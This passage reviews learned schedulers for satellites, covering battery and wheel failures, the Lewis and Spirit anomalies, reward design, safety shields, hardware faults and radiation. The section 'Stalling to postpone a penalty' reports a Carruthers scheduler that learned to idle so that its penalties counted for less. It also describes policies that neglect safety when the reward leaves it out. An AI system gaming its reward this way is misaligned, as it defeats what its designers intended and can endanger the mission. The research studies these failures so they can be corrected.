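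As the battery voltage falls, the protective circuits switch off equipment. If they switch off the transmitter, the pictures stay in the buffer and the ground stops receiving data about the fault. If they switch off the heaters, the propellant may freeze, and then the thrusters can't take momentum out of the wheels, which is the satellite's normal way of solving the problem that started the decline.

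How fast this happens depends strongly on how the satellite rotates. If it tumbles so that its panels face every direction equally often, they receive on average a quarter of the light they would get facing the Sun. With 60 minutes of sunlight per orbit, panels that can deliver 272 W would then average about 43 W over the orbit, which is enough for a satellite that needs 20 W but not for one that needs 80 W. If the satellite instead spins steadily with its panels edge-on to the Sun, the panels generate almost no power.

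The chain can also start with the battery. If low voltage switches off the wheel motors, the satellite loses attitude control, and its solar panels may turn away from the Sun when the battery most needs charging. A scheduler could cause this by taking a few extra pictures before an eclipse, even if every wheel works and none is near its speed limit.

Charging and desaturation can also compete for time in sunlight, which lasts about 60 minutes per orbit when the eclipse lasts 35. A scheduler can reduce this conflict by desaturating during the eclipse, if the battery has enough energy. By default, BSK-RL's satellite points its panels at the Sun while it desaturates, so the two tasks hardly conflict. The satellite in Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub's curriculum-learning study faces the Earth while it desaturates. Its thrusters draw 80 W for three minutes, so each desaturation uses 4 Wh and may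 also take up three minutes of good sunlight.

When charging the battery and slowing the reaction wheels are both urgent, their order matters. Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub's hand-written safety rule always charges first. This is sensible if the battery will run out sooner, but not if a wheel is so close to its limit that turning towards the Sun would saturate it. A policy given both the battery charge and the wheel speeds could learn to distinguish these cases, but only if its training includes enough moments when the battery is low and a wheel is near its limit.

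### The loss of Lewis

NASA's Lewis satellite, an Earth-observation spacecraft built by the American company TRW and launched on 23 August 1997, lost control of its attitude, which drained its battery. It had no learned scheduler. NASA's *Lewis Spacecraft Mission Failure Investigation Board Final Report* (1998) traces the loss to a flawed safe mode, the minimal configuration in which a spacecraft stops its mission, turns its solar panels toward the Sun and waits for commands from the ground.

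Lewis's safe mode was supposed to keep the solar panels towards the Sun for at least 72 hours without help. It fired thrusters to keep the satellite's intermediate axis pointed at the Sun. This is the principal axis with the middle moment of inertia, and a rigid body's spin about it is unstable. Active control can suppress the instability, but Lewis relied on a single gyroscope that measured rotation about only two axes and could not sense a spin about the one that pointed at the Sun.

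The first warning came two days after launch, when controllers lost contact with Lewis for two orbits. When they found it again, its battery was 43% discharged and its panels were about 28 degrees off the Sun in each of two directions. That would have reduced their power by only about a fifth, so earlier in the gap the panels must have pointed much further away, or the satellite must have stopped charging for some other reason. The controllers put Lewis into its safe mode, and the battery recharged fully. After watching it stay stable for four hours, the only crew went off shift for about nine hours.

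While they were away, the thrusters fired so often that the onboard processor classified them as faulty and disabled the first set. The backup processor took over with the second set, then disabled it for the same reason. With nothing controlling its attitude, Lewis drifted into a flat spin, a rotation about its most stable axis, which left the panels edge-on to the Sun.

The depth of discharge was about 72% when the crew discovered the spin and 82% by the next contact. If the battery kept losing ten percentage points between contacts, it would be empty before the second contact after that. Each contact lasted only about five minutes, so the crew had to prepare a rescue in a hurry. They re-enabled the backup thrusters and sent commands for three one-second firings to slow the spin, but they had addressed the second and third commands incorrectly, and Lewis carried out only the first. That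 contact, on 26 August, was the last, and Lewis burned up in the atmosphere a month later.

The diagnosis was harder because controllers had been unable to play back the onboard recorder, which held the data from launch, and so did not know why Lewis had already switched processors once. The effect was similar to losing health data in a full buffer, although the recorder wasn't full. NASA's *Misapplication of Heritage Systems, Subsystems and Validation Tools on the Lewis Spacecraft* (1998) adds that engineers had wrongly carried over the attitude-control design and its simulation from an earlier mission. The tests therefore missed the instability.

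Even a perfect learned scheduler would probably not have saved Lewis. A command to charge would have needed working attitude control, which the processor had switched off, and the actions in the Colorado studies do not include re-enabling thrusters. The loss is not evidence that learned schedulers make bad decisions, but it matters for the guards around them, because a guard that responds to trouble by choosing "charge" or calling safe mode depends on those functions working. It is also a warning about staffing, because onboard schedulers are attractive partly for letting people watch the satellite less closely, and NASA's board found that inadequate monitoring had made Lewis's design error fatal.

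### Spirit's memory fault

The Mars rover Spirit nearly failed in January 2004, less than three weeks after landing. A fault prevented communication with Earth for several days, according to *The Mars Rover Spirit FLASH Anomaly*, by Reeves and Neilson of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which operated the rover.

Spirit had 128 megabytes of working memory and 256 megabytes of flash memory, which kept its contents when the computer switched off. The Los Angeles Times' *Rover Has Spirit but Not Enough Memory* reported that the working memory could not handle the huge number of files that had built up during the flight to Mars. To use the flash memory, the computer had to keep a directory of the flash files in working memory, and the directory grew with every file, however small. Eventually, no task that needed more memory could run. NASA's *MER Spirit Flash Memory Anomaly* (2004) attributes the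 fault to wrong configuration settings in the operating-system software.

The computer then reset itself. On restarting, it tried to read the same files, ran out of working memory and reset again. Spirit normally switched its computer off at night to save energy, but the repeated restarts kept it on while the solar panels were producing nothing, which used up the rover's battery.

Engineers regained control by starting the computer without using the flash memory. They then deleted thousands of files, and by 1 February the rover was starting up normally (Spaceflight Now, *Thousands of files deleted on Spirit to fix computer trouble*, 2004). A few days later the team erased and reformatted the flash memory. Mission manager Jennifer Trosper told Rayl (2004) that this restored Spirit to "like new" condition.

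Spirit had no learned scheduler either, and better planning would not have corrected the wrong settings. A scheduler that deleted old files sooner might have delayed the fault, but the Colorado policies have no action for deleting files and observe only what fraction of the data buffer is full. On Spirit, that fraction could have looked safe while the directory was running out of room. Once the fault began, a neural network on the same computer might not have had enough working memory to run.

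Standard training would not prepare a policy for this kind of failure, because in the simulator a full buffer never affects the computer. BSK-RL has an optional setting that ends the episode when the buffer fills, and a policy trained with it could learn to keep some space free. But the setting counts bits, not files, so the policy would still have no reason to avoid storing thousands of small files.

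## How training can produce unsafe schedules

A learned scheduler may neglect charging, even if training worked as designed, when the reward leaves out the battery or the training simulation ends before the battery runs low. Researchers have measured how often this happens by running trained policies without a shield.

### Safety limits left out of the reward

*Shielded Deep Reinforcement Learning for Complex Spacecraft Tasking* (Reed, Schaub and Lahijanian, 2024) reports the most direct test. Every three minutes, the policy chooses one of four modes for a simulated satellite: charge the battery, desaturate the wheels, take images in mode A, or take images in mode B.

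Reed and colleagues described the satellite's job in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. Their simple task has two parts:

F (good image of the target)

G not (charge below 20% or wheel speed above 80% of the maximum)

F means "eventually" and G means "always". An image is good if the target is in view, the camera points within 0.008 radians (about half a degree) of it, and the satellite is turning very slowly.

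A program converts these formulas into an automaton, a small chart of the stages of the task. The policy earns a reward when it completes the task. If the formula includes the safety part, breaking a limit subtracts one point from the reward and ends the episode. After a success, the automaton returns to its first stage, so the policy can earn another reward by taking another image.

Reed and colleagues trained one policy on the imaging part alone and another on both parts, then ran each policy 1,000 times for 300 minutes. They repeated the comparison on a harder task that required five good images in alternating modes within three orbits, with random orbits and targets.

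| Task | Reward covers | Imaging task completed | Safety limit broken | Spacecraft lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One target | Imaging only | 99.6% | 27.1% | 3.4% |
| One target | Imaging and safety | 99.0% | 3.5% | 0% |
| Five images | Imaging only | 92.7% | 55.3% | 10.9% |
| Five images | Imaging and safety | 90.9% | 11.7% | 1.4% |

The imaging-only policy broke the limits so often because breaking them did not affect its reward. A charge of 19% earned the same reward as 60% if the satellite could still take its next picture. In one example run, the imaging-only policy continued to favour imaging after photographing the target, while the safety-trained policy used that time to protect the spacecraft.

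Adding safety to the reward reduced imaging success by less than two percentage points in each task, but the policy was still not safe enough to fly alone. If every three-orbit period carried the same 1.4% risk, about a third of satellites would be lost within 90 orbits, or about six days.

Leaving the danger out of the simulation is worse than leaving it out of the reward. Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub trained a policy on a simulated satellite with an oversized battery and a very high wheel-speed limit. On the ordinary satellite, the policy failed in every run, after 2.38 orbits on average. *Shielded training with action masking and action replacement*, a published example of this set-up from Schaub's AVS Lab, makes the battery 1,000 times larger than normal and the wheel-speed limit ten times higher.

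Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub's ordinary policy also earned reward only for pictures, but a failure in training made it lose all the pictures it could have taken later. That loss was enough to teach it to charge and desaturate most of the time.

### Rewards that come too rarely

A policy can be unsafe even when the reward used to train it includes safety. Reed and colleagues adapted an earlier method that gives a reward only when the whole task is complete. On the five-image task with safety limits, which is represented by a seven-state automaton, a policy trained with the earlier method lost the spacecraft in 38.9% of runs. A policy trained with their version, which also rewards each step towards completion, lost it in 1.4%.

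An untrained policy chooses its modes more or less at random, so it very rarely takes five good images in the right order. Under the earlier method, an episode with four good images scores no better than one with none. Keeping the battery charged also earns no reward until the policy starts finishing the task. Nearly all episodes therefore score the same, which leaves few better and worse outcomes for training to compare when it adjusts the network.

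Reed and colleagues attribute the difference almost entirely to this scarcity of reward. Their version also subtracts a point for breaking a safety limit, which may explain part of the improvement. Both policies trained for 460,000 steps, and the one with the rarer reward might have improved with more training.

With intermediate rewards, the policy with the highest score may not be the one most likely to complete the task. Under the earlier method, the total reward is directly related to the probability of completing the task, but rewarding partial progress weakens this relation. In Reed and colleagues' tests, policies with higher scores still completed the task more often.

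### Three orbits of training, ninety orbits of flight

Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub's 90-orbit tests were thirty times as long as the training episodes. Without a shield, the spacecraft survived 49.8% of the runs under the ordinary policy and 76.67% under the policy trained with a steady external torque.

If the risk is the same in every orbit, the ordinary policy's survival rate of 49.8% over 90 orbits means a loss rate of about 0.8% per orbit. In a three-orbit test, it would survive about 98% of the time and look fairly safe. The torque-trained policy would survive about 99% of three-orbit tests, but would still lose half of its satellites in just over two weeks.

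Short training episodes can hide a slow loss of battery charge, just as they can hide the build-up of wheel momentum. If a policy uses slightly more energy than it collects, the battery might lose 2% of its capacity each orbit. A satellite that starts a three-orbit episode at 40% charge would still have 34% at the end, and the next episode would start with a new random charge. In continuous flight, the same policy would empty a full battery in 50 orbits.

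The policy trained with external torque probably survived longer because its training was harsher than the test. AVS Lab's example run lists an external torque of zero for its ordinary environment. If the 90-orbit tests used the same default, the policy had a margin because it had learned to manage a torque that was absent from the tests. Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub describe this policy as the more conservative of the two.

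Late in the long tests, the satellite also had fewer targets left than it usually did in training, because a satellite gradually runs out of targets to photograph over 90 orbits. AVS Lab notes this problem and describes a later version of the test that reveals a new target whenever the satellite photographs one. The unfamiliar shortage of targets may have caused some of the failures in the original test, but the published survival rates do not separate its effect from that of flying longer.

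Policies trained on longer episodes failed less often and collected more reward in a curriculum-learning study by Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub. They trained policies for the ground-scanning satellite in episodes of either 90 or 450 three-minute decisions, then tested each policy for up to 11,250 decisions, or about 23 days. On a degraded satellite, with half the battery capacity, weaker solar panels and triple the external torque, the longer episodes cut the failure rate by more than half in some cases.

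Training on a whole mission is difficult because longer episodes leave fewer fresh starts for the same amount of computation. Five million training steps make up about 55,600 episodes of 90 decisions but only about 11,100 of 450, so the policy trains on fewer starting combinations of battery charge and wheel speed. Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub doubt that results would keep improving as episodes get longer. Every training method they tried still produced at least one failure in the 23-day tests.

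### How much later pictures count

The discount factor, γ, determines how much immediate reward a policy gives up to keep the satellite working later. A reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ.

For example, suppose a satellite can take one picture, worth one point, in each three-minute step. Its battery will run out in an hour, or 20 steps, unless it skips the next five pictures to charge. If it charges, it can continue indefinitely. With a discount factor of γ per step, the five skipped pictures have a present value of (1 − γ⁵)/(1 − γ) points, and all the pictures after the first hour have a present value of γ²⁰/(1 − γ) points.

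| Discount factor per step | Cost of giving up five pictures | Value of all pictures after the first hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.1 | 1.2 |
| 0.99 | 4.9 | 82 |
| 0.999 | 5.0 | 980 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy lets the battery run out, so training that worked perfectly would produce a satellite that fails within an hour. With the Colorado group's discount factor of 0.999, charging gains nearly 200 times as much discounted reward as it gives up, even though the reward function has no term for the battery.

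How training treats the end of an episode affects whether a scheduler learns to drain its battery. If nothing counts after the last step, a satellite with 22 steps left would give up five pictures after the episode to gain two before it ends, so the policy would learn to drain the battery in the last hour. A real mission has no such cutoff, and the policy might drain the battery at the wrong time.

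Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub avoid this by treating their episodes as truncated. After three orbits, the training program adds an estimate of the reward the satellite would have received if it had continued. The estimate comes from a value network, a second neural network that learns to predict future reward. This network learns only from three-orbit episodes, so it can easily miss slow changes that become dangerous after 20 or 50 orbits.

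Their policy also receives the time since the episode began, as a fraction of the episode's length. If the software divides by the length of a training episode, this number reaches 30 in a 90-orbit run, far above its maximum of 1 in training. If the software divides by the length of the full run, the number rises 30 times more slowly than in training. Stephenson and colleagues note that, in theory, a policy trained on truncated episodes does not need this input. Leaving it out would remove one difference between training and flight.

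### Penalties for failure

The obvious remedy is to subtract points when the satellite fails. But a penalty does not forbid failure. As Lu and colleagues put it, it allows the policy to trade performance against violations. Suppose a picture is worth g points and taking it adds a probability p of losing the satellite. The picture is worth taking if

g > p (V + P)

where V is the future reward that the satellite would lose by failing and P is the penalty.

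The Colorado group has used failure penalties of different sizes. The ground-scanning satellite loses one point for failing. AVS Lab's example for the imaging satellite offers a choice between no penalty and a ten-point penalty, which equals the value of ten pictures of the highest priority.

Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub set the penalty to zero for all three policies in their 90-orbit tests. They based this on an earlier conference paper, in which Stephenson and Schaub found that policies trained with no penalty and no shield, then deployed with a shield, did better than policies trained with a large penalty.

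When the discount factor is near one, a failure already loses the policy a large amount of future reward. If the policy earns half a point per step on average, its expected discounted future reward, V, is about 500 points at a discount factor of 0.999. It should then refuse a half-point picture if taking it adds more than 0.1 percentage points to the risk of failure. A ten-point penalty for failure changes that threshold by only about 2%.

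A much larger penalty for failure can hinder learning early in training, when the policy still fails often. At that stage, a policy that lasts 40 steps may earn about 20 points. If failure subtracts 1,000 points, the pictures hardly affect the score, and the easiest way to improve it is to charge constantly and avoid imaging. The policy may then take too few pictures to learn which ones are safe.

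The shield used in the test prevents most failures under either policy, so training with a large penalty brings little benefit and still reduces the number of pictures taken. The finding therefore applies only to satellites with a working shield. Without one, the ordinary zero-penalty policy lost half its satellites in six days. The finding also compares only zero with a large penalty, so a moderate penalty might do better than either.

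Stephenson and colleagues later trained five policies with different penalties for each distribution of targets and tested them all with a shield. They treat the size of the penalty as a setting engineers have to tune. But AVS Lab's documentation describes negative rewards for unsafe states as "prone to issues" and without guarantees.

Penalising the choice that leads towards danger may work better than penalising the failure itself. In *Safety and Performance Considerations in Shielded Autonomous Spacecraft Tasking* (2026), Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub used a shield to replace unsafe actions during training and penalised policies for each replacement. In later tests, these policies collected more reward and needed fewer corrections. Such a penalty comes right after the bad choice, while a penalty for an empty battery may come an hour later, after many other choices.

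Engineers can also make the simulation harsher instead of changing the reward. Whitney and Melville plot which action their policy chooses at each combination of battery charge and wheel speed. If the plot shows that the policy waits too long to charge, they can reduce the simulated battery's capacity or increase the power draw, so that more training episodes end with an empty battery.

This method can also be overdone. In one part of their curriculum-learning study, Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub started episodes with the battery anywhere from empty to full and the wheels at any speed up to their limit. The resulting policies failed less often, but many also collected less reward, especially when the battery was small and the external torque strong. Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub conclude that these policies had failed too often in training and become overly cautious.

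More moderate changes can improve both safety and performance. In the journal version of the study, Mantovani and Schaub (2026) report that harsher or more varied training reduced failures by 63% and raised the median reward by 2.8% in a group of satellites with different batteries and external torques.

### Stalling to postpone a penalty

A policy can also raise its score in ways its designers did not intend. *Deep RL for Fast Long-Horizon Operations Scheduling on NASA's Carruthers Geocorona Observatory* (Zhang, Craig and Waldrop, 2026) describes a clear case from a real mission. Carruthers observes the outermost part of the Earth's atmosphere. Its learned scheduler runs on the ground and plans weeks of observations in advance.

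The spacecraft has to observe a varied set of stars to calibrate the instrument. Every two simulated days, the training program checked how accurately the chosen stars would calibrate the instrument. An early version of the reward gave the policy only penalties, which were larger when the calibration was worse.

The policy could choose among blocks of observations of different lengths, or do nothing for 30 seconds. It learned to do nothing repeatedly. Because each idle step was so short, the policy could take many more steps before the next penalty.

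If training discounts rewards by the number of steps, a policy can reduce the weight of a later penalty by idling, because idling adds steps. With normal observation blocks, two days take about 30 decisions, so at a discount factor of 0.999 a penalty at the end of that period keeps 97% of its weight. If the policy idles, two days take 5,760 decisions and the penalty keeps only 0.3%. Discounting by elapsed time, as Stephenson and colleagues did for their imaging satellite, should remove most of this advantage, because the discount over two days is then the same regardless of the number of steps.

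Zhang and colleagues fixed the problem with two changes. At calibration checks after the first, they rewarded the policy for improving on the previous result, so a useful star observation now earned a reward. They also added a small penalty for each idle step. During training, episodes shortened from roughly 2,000 steps to 1,700, partly because the policy learned to avoid idling.

The new reward may contain a weaker incentive of the same kind. Improvements tend to be small late in the schedule, so Zhang and colleagues multiply each improvement by a factor that rises from 1 at the start to 30 at the end. In principle, a policy could earn more reward by saving the most useful stars for later. Zhang and colleagues do not report that this happened, and the final schedules calibrated the instrument better than those from three simpler methods.

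Stalling left the Carruthers schedule empty, which wastes observing time but does not endanger the spacecraft. Stalling could do real damage if the scheduler were on board a satellite in low orbit. If it kept choosing to drift, external torque could saturate a wheel in about a day and a half.

*A physics-constrained deep reinforcement learning method for autonomous mission planning* (2026) describes a planner for a future probe to Saturn's moon Titan. Its reward also includes a small idle penalty to prevent excessive caution, while a separate penalty for heavy resource use pushes the policy the other way. The two penalties need to be balanced because a spacecraft that is charging its battery can look idle. If the idle penalty also applies to charging and is too large, the policy will again learn to take pictures when it should be charging.

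## Hardware faults and conditions absent from training

After a reaction wheel fails, a policy trained on a healthy satellite may still choose "charge" at the right moment, but the battery keeps draining if the satellite can no longer turn its panels to the Sun.

### When an action loses its effect

A hardware fault changes G, the part of the training loop that turns an action into the next state, but the policy keeps choosing the actions that worked best before the change. Lu and colleagues give a simple model of a faulty actuator, which along one axis is

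u_applied = (1 − e) u_commanded + b

Here e is the share of the torque that the fault removes, from 0 for a healthy wheel to 1 for one that no longer responds to commands, and b is an unwanted extra torque.

The Colorado policies receive the angle between the panels and the Sun, so they can react when the panels point the wrong way. However, an ordinary network keeps no memory of earlier steps, so it can't compare the angle before and after a charging command to detect that the command failed.

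### Faults in a three-orbit test

Nagano and Schaub trained a policy without faults and tested it on their four-wheel satellite with one fault at a time. They ran each fault setting 350 times, using 50 random seeds for each of seven target counts from 1,000 to 10,000. Every run lasted up to three orbits and began with the fault already present. A rule-based shield forced the satellite to charge when the battery fell below 25%, and to desaturate its wheels when any wheel passed 70% of its maximum speed.

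| Fault | Settings tested | Little effect | Safety much worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wheel uncontrollable | Each of the four wheels | None | Mainly wheels 1 and 2 |
| Power limit on wheel 1 | 0.001 to 10 W | Above 5 W | 0.01 W or less |
| Friction in wheel 1 | 10 to 1,000 times normal | Below 100 times | 400 times or more |
| Smaller battery | 10% to 90% of normal capacity | Above 90% | 40% or less |
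| Speed sensor of wheel 1 | Off, or stuck at its first reading | Both | Neither |

The policy lost roughly 70% or more of its usual reward when any one wheel failed. Wheels 1 and 2 mattered most because they turn the satellite sideways and along its track, and the satellite makes these turns constantly when it takes pictures or charges.

Any three of the four wheels can together produce torque in every direction, but the flight software kept dividing the work among all four after wheel 1 failed. If it used the standard method, which minimises the sum of the squared wheel torques, wheel 1 would normally supply five-sixths of any torque about its own axis. Without it, only a sixth of the commanded torque about that axis would reach the satellite. The software also slows the wheels with torques that cancel out only if all four wheels respond, so with one wheel dead, these torques turn the satellite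 and work against the attitude controller.

A power limit has a similar but more gradual effect. Since power is torque times speed, a wheel spinning at 450 rpm (47 rad/s) with a 1 W limit can give only about 21 mN·m, a tenth of its normal maximum. A 60-degree turn using that wheel alone would take nearly three minutes, but a target stays in view for at most two. With a 0.01 W limit, the same turn would take about 26 minutes. With a 0.001 W limit, the wheel's torque at that speed would be less than the external torque of 0.1 mN·m, so it couldn't hold the satellite still.

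The motor's maximum torque explains the friction threshold. Normal friction in the simulated wheel is 0.5 mN·m, and 400 times this is 0.2 N·m, exactly the maximum torque, so the motor can no longer speed the wheel up. The satellite survived high friction much more often than a severe power limit, and even at 1,000 times normal friction, roughly 80% of the runs that would have survived without the fault still did.

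### Why forced charging did not save the satellite

The shield can replace an imaging command with a charging command, but the satellite needs its wheels for both. If a weak wheel cannot turn the panels to the Sun, the battery may not fill even if the shield repeats the charging command every minute.

The timing of the failures supports this explanation. An eclipse takes up at most about 38% of the orbit. With the power limit at 0.01 W, 35% of failures happened in eclipse, about what one would expect if darkness made no difference. The satellite was running out of energy even in sunlight.

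With a smaller battery, the satellite could still turn but often couldn't store enough energy for the eclipse. At 40% of normal capacity, 98% of failures happened during eclipse. The shield's threshold is 25% of capacity. If that means the reduced capacity, the threshold drops from 40 Wh to 16 Wh. A satellite that draws 80 W, the higher of the two possible loads calculated earlier, would use 16 Wh in 12 minutes. If the shield first intervenes just after the satellite enters shadow, its charging command comes too late.

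Most failures caused by high friction also occurred in eclipse (81% at 400 times normal friction and 85% at 1,000 times). Nagano and Schaub attribute this to the extra power the wheels consume.

### The speed sensor and the length of the test

A broken wheel-speed sensor had little effect because the attitude controller commands torque and does not need the wheel's speed. The policy kept roughly 90% or more of its reward. A few runs still failed, since a wrong reading can prevent desaturation when the satellite needs it.

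Three orbits are too few to show how serious this could become, because external torque alone would take about nine orbits to bring even the wheel that starts fastest to its limit. On a longer flight, a sensor that is off or stuck at its starting value would never show a speed above 70%, so its wheel could not trigger the shield.

The study also leaves out sudden failures, such as a wheel failing halfway through a fast turn or just before an eclipse. Nagano and Schaub always introduced the fault at the beginning, although the simulator can start one at any time, as BSK-RL's example shows.

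### Training with broken wheels

In *Enhancing Fault Resilience in RL-Based Satellite Autonomous Task Scheduling*, Nagano and Schaub tried to make the policy more resilient to faults. They trained a new baseline with curriculum learning, which makes training gradually harder. The simulated battery capacity fell from 160 Wh to 64 Wh during training, while the external torque rose from 0.01 to 0.4 mN·m. Each episode lasted 15 orbits, and none included a broken wheel.

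On a healthy satellite, the baseline survived all 350 three-orbit runs with the shield and 349 without it. It also handled some faults better than the first policy. It survived roughly 95% of runs with extreme friction and had no failures with a broken speed sensor. With a dead wheel, it still lost most of its reward and often lost the satellite.

Nagano and Schaub then trained several policies with a dead wheel in half the training episodes. They also tried switching the dead wheel off, so that the software controlled the satellite with the other three.

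| Approach | Information about the fault | Result with a dead wheel, compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Training with dead wheels | None | Survival up by as much as about 20%, but generally less reward |
| The same, with a memory network | Past observations only | Learned to charge effectively only after about 30 million steps |
| The same, with a warning | Whether a wheel has failed | Up to about three times the survival, and more reward |
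| The same, with the wheel's number | Which wheel has failed | Similar survival to the warning, with still more reward |
| Baseline policy, dead wheel switched off | Used by the flight software, not by the policy | Large gains, but lower survival than with the wheel's number when wheel 1 or 2 had failed |

Desaturation achieves little when a wheel is dead, because that wheel can't unload its momentum, so the policy without fault information learned to charge more often instead. This helped the satellite survive, but the policy took the same precautions on a healthy satellite and collected fewer pictures. A policy that received the number of the faulty wheel could limit the extra charging to the cases that needed it.

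The percentage gains in reward are large, more than 1,000% in some cases, mainly because the baseline earned so little. If a policy keeps only 5% of its normal reward after a fault, a 1,000% gain brings it to 55%.

When wheel 1 or 2 had failed, simply switching it off earned about as much reward as the best policy, so much of the problem seems to lie in the attitude control below the scheduler. Nagano and Schaub did not train a policy on a satellite that switches off its failed wheel, and such a policy might do better than either method alone.

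Partly working wheels were harder to train for. Another policy trained with random power limits, friction and sensor faults. Its inputs identified the affected wheel but not the type or severity of the fault. It generally did better than the baseline under power limits and mild friction. At 400 and 1,000 times normal friction, it failed more often than the baseline, especially with many targets, apparently because the baseline was more cautious. In the sensor tests, which included healthy satellites, it failed in 3 of 1,050 runs and collected roughly 20% to 60% more reward than the baseline.

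Engineers can't simulate every possible fault, and Nagano and Schaub warn that a policy trained on faults may adapt to the common ones at the expense of rare, severe ones. All their policies with fault information relied on a perfect diagnosis. They did not test how a policy performs when the diagnosis is wrong, for example when it is told that wheel 2 has failed but the broken one is wheel 1.

Other researchers estimate the fault on board or make the attitude controller tolerate it. Lu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) combined estimates of lost and added torque with safe reinforcement learning, and kept a simulated imaging satellite pointed at its moving target despite actuator faults. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Satellite Attitude Control* (2025) describes a learned attitude controller for a small satellite with three wheels. The controller ran on representative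 flight hardware and completed a turn with one wheel failed. A scheduler could benefit from such a controller without retraining, because the "charge" action would again point the panels at the Sun. But according to the paper, reinforcement learning does not guarantee stability in every situation.

### Sensor errors and slow changes

Sensor errors give the policy a false observation but don't change the satellite's physics. In the loop's notation, they change Z instead of G. Nagano and Schaub tested wrong measurements only from wheel-speed sensors.

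The battery reading is probably the most worrying one. A satellite can estimate its state of charge by adding up the energy that flows in and out. If the measured power is wrong by 0.5 W on average, the estimate drifts by 0.8 Wh per orbit, or 0.5% of a 160 Wh battery's capacity. After 50 orbits, a little over three days, the battery could be empty while the reading is still 25%. A shield that uses the same reading would not yet have intervened. Real power systems can limit this drift by checking the estimate against the battery's voltage.

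Ageing changes the satellite more slowly. A worn battery is much like the smaller batteries in Nagano and Schaub's tests, where reward fell gradually and safety became much worse only at 40% capacity. A designer could hope to notice the wear and adapt before it becomes dangerous.

Operators can adapt to a change by retraining the scheduler. Zhang and colleagues can train a new scheduler for the Carruthers observatory in under six hours, so they don't need one policy that works under all future conditions. Retraining suits a scheduler that runs on the ground, where operators can measure the change and update the simulation. If the scheduler runs on board a satellite, they would also have to upload the new network. Retraining would not help if a reaction wheel failed between two ground contacts and the battery ran out before the second.

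### Radiation and the network's weights

Radiation can change the policy itself. A charged particle that passes through a memory chip can flip a stored bit. If that bit belongs to one of the network's weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training, the network will use the wrong value until the software reloads the correct one.

*A Case for Application-Aware Space Radiation Tolerance in Orbital Computing* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) cites a rate of about 4.76 × 10⁻⁷ bit flips per bit per day, recorded over three years on the Jason-2 satellite. At that rate, a 40-megabyte program would have more than 150 flips a day. Jason-2 flew at 1,336 km, where the zone of intense radiation over the South Atlantic is larger than at lower altitudes, so a satellite at 500 km may have fewer flips.

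A scheduler's network is much smaller. Nagano and Schaub's has two layers of 512 neurons. With the 181 inputs in BSK-RL's fault example and 34 possible actions, it contains about 373,000 weights. At Jason-2's rate, it would have about six bit flips a day with 32-bit weights, or between one and two with 8-bit weights.

Most of these flips would probably do little harm. In *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, Ma and Bloom (2026) simulated radiation damage in 8-bit networks that predict quantities such as house prices and the remaining life of jet engines. The share of bits that had to be corrupted to raise a network's error by 5% ranged from about 0.06% to 2.3%, depending on the task. In the 8-bit version of the scheduler's network, even 0.06% would mean nearly 1,900 flips, which would take more than three years to build up.

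Which bits flip matters more than how many. When Ma and Bloom flipped bits at each position in the 8-bit weights, the top two positions accounted for 87% of the damage. A 32-bit floating-point weight can change far more, because some of its bits store an exponent. Flipping the highest exponent bit turns a weight of 0.05 into about 1.7 × 10³⁷, which makes the neuron's other inputs negligible. At six flips a day spread evenly over the bits, a flip would hit the highest exponent bit of some weight once every five or six days.

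In *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026), researchers put a chip running a small neural network into a neutron beam and counted 492 flipped bits in the memory that held its weights, about one every 46 seconds. The network used only 3.9% of that memory, so a flip hit a bit the network used about once every 20 minutes. The beam was far more intense than the radiation in orbit, so these times do not apply to a satellite.

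None of these experiments used a learned scheduler, and a prediction error doesn't necessarily lead to a bad schedule. A scheduler chooses the action with the highest score, so a small error changes the choice only if the top actions are nearly tied. When a bit flip changes the choice, the network may repeat the mistake whenever a similar situation comes up.

Such mistakes are hard to notice. Many computers have a watchdog, a timer that restarts the system when a program stops responding. Wang and colleagues point out that a network with damaged weights usually keeps running but gives wrong results, so the watchdog doesn't react. It also doesn't react if a flipped bit changes the charge reading just before the network uses it.

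Error-correcting memory stores extra bits to repair damaged values. In Ma and Bloom's tests, a standard code that repairs one flipped bit at a time let the networks withstand 1.62 times as much damage before their error rose by 5%. For a 50% rise, the factor was only 1.07, because a single particle can flip several neighbouring bits. Ma and Bloom then trained networks with simulated damage and added software that repairs suspicious weights during use. This raised the factors to 2.04 and 1.96, with a median accuracy loss of 0.3% on undamaged networks.

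A scheduler is small enough for simpler protection to be practical. Wang and colleagues describe a radiation-hardened computer with only 2 megabytes of memory, far too little for the image-recognition networks they study. The scheduler's weights would take up about 1.5 megabytes at 32 bits each, or 0.4 at 8 bits. Since the weights don't change in flight, the software could also compute a checksum (a short number that changes if the data change) before each decision, and reload the weights from a protected copy if the checksum has changed. Radiation damage to the weights therefore looks much easier to manage than a failed wheel, which software can't repair.

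### Fault detection and safe mode

Satellites have long carried automatic fault detection, which in its simplest form checks whether each measurement is within a permitted range. If a measurement is outside its range, the satellite traditionally enters safe mode.

Range checks work well for clear failures, but they can miss a fault that leaves every reading in its normal range. In *Simulating Fault Protection and GNC Interactions for System-Level Behavior Assessments*, Fesq, Sternberg and colleagues (2025) connected a diagnosis program to a simulated attitude-control system with spare sensors and actuators. The program runs a model of the hardware in parallel and compares the model's behaviour with the hardware's.

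| Method | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Range check | A battery that is too low or a wheel that is too fast | A wrong reading within the normal range |
| Watchdog | A program that stops responding | A program that gives wrong answers |
| Comparison with a hardware model | A wheel that doesn't respond to its command | A fault that the model and its sensors can't distinguish from normal behaviour |
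| Learned pattern of normal behaviour | An unusual vibration or slow change | A fault whose pattern the detector doesn't measure |

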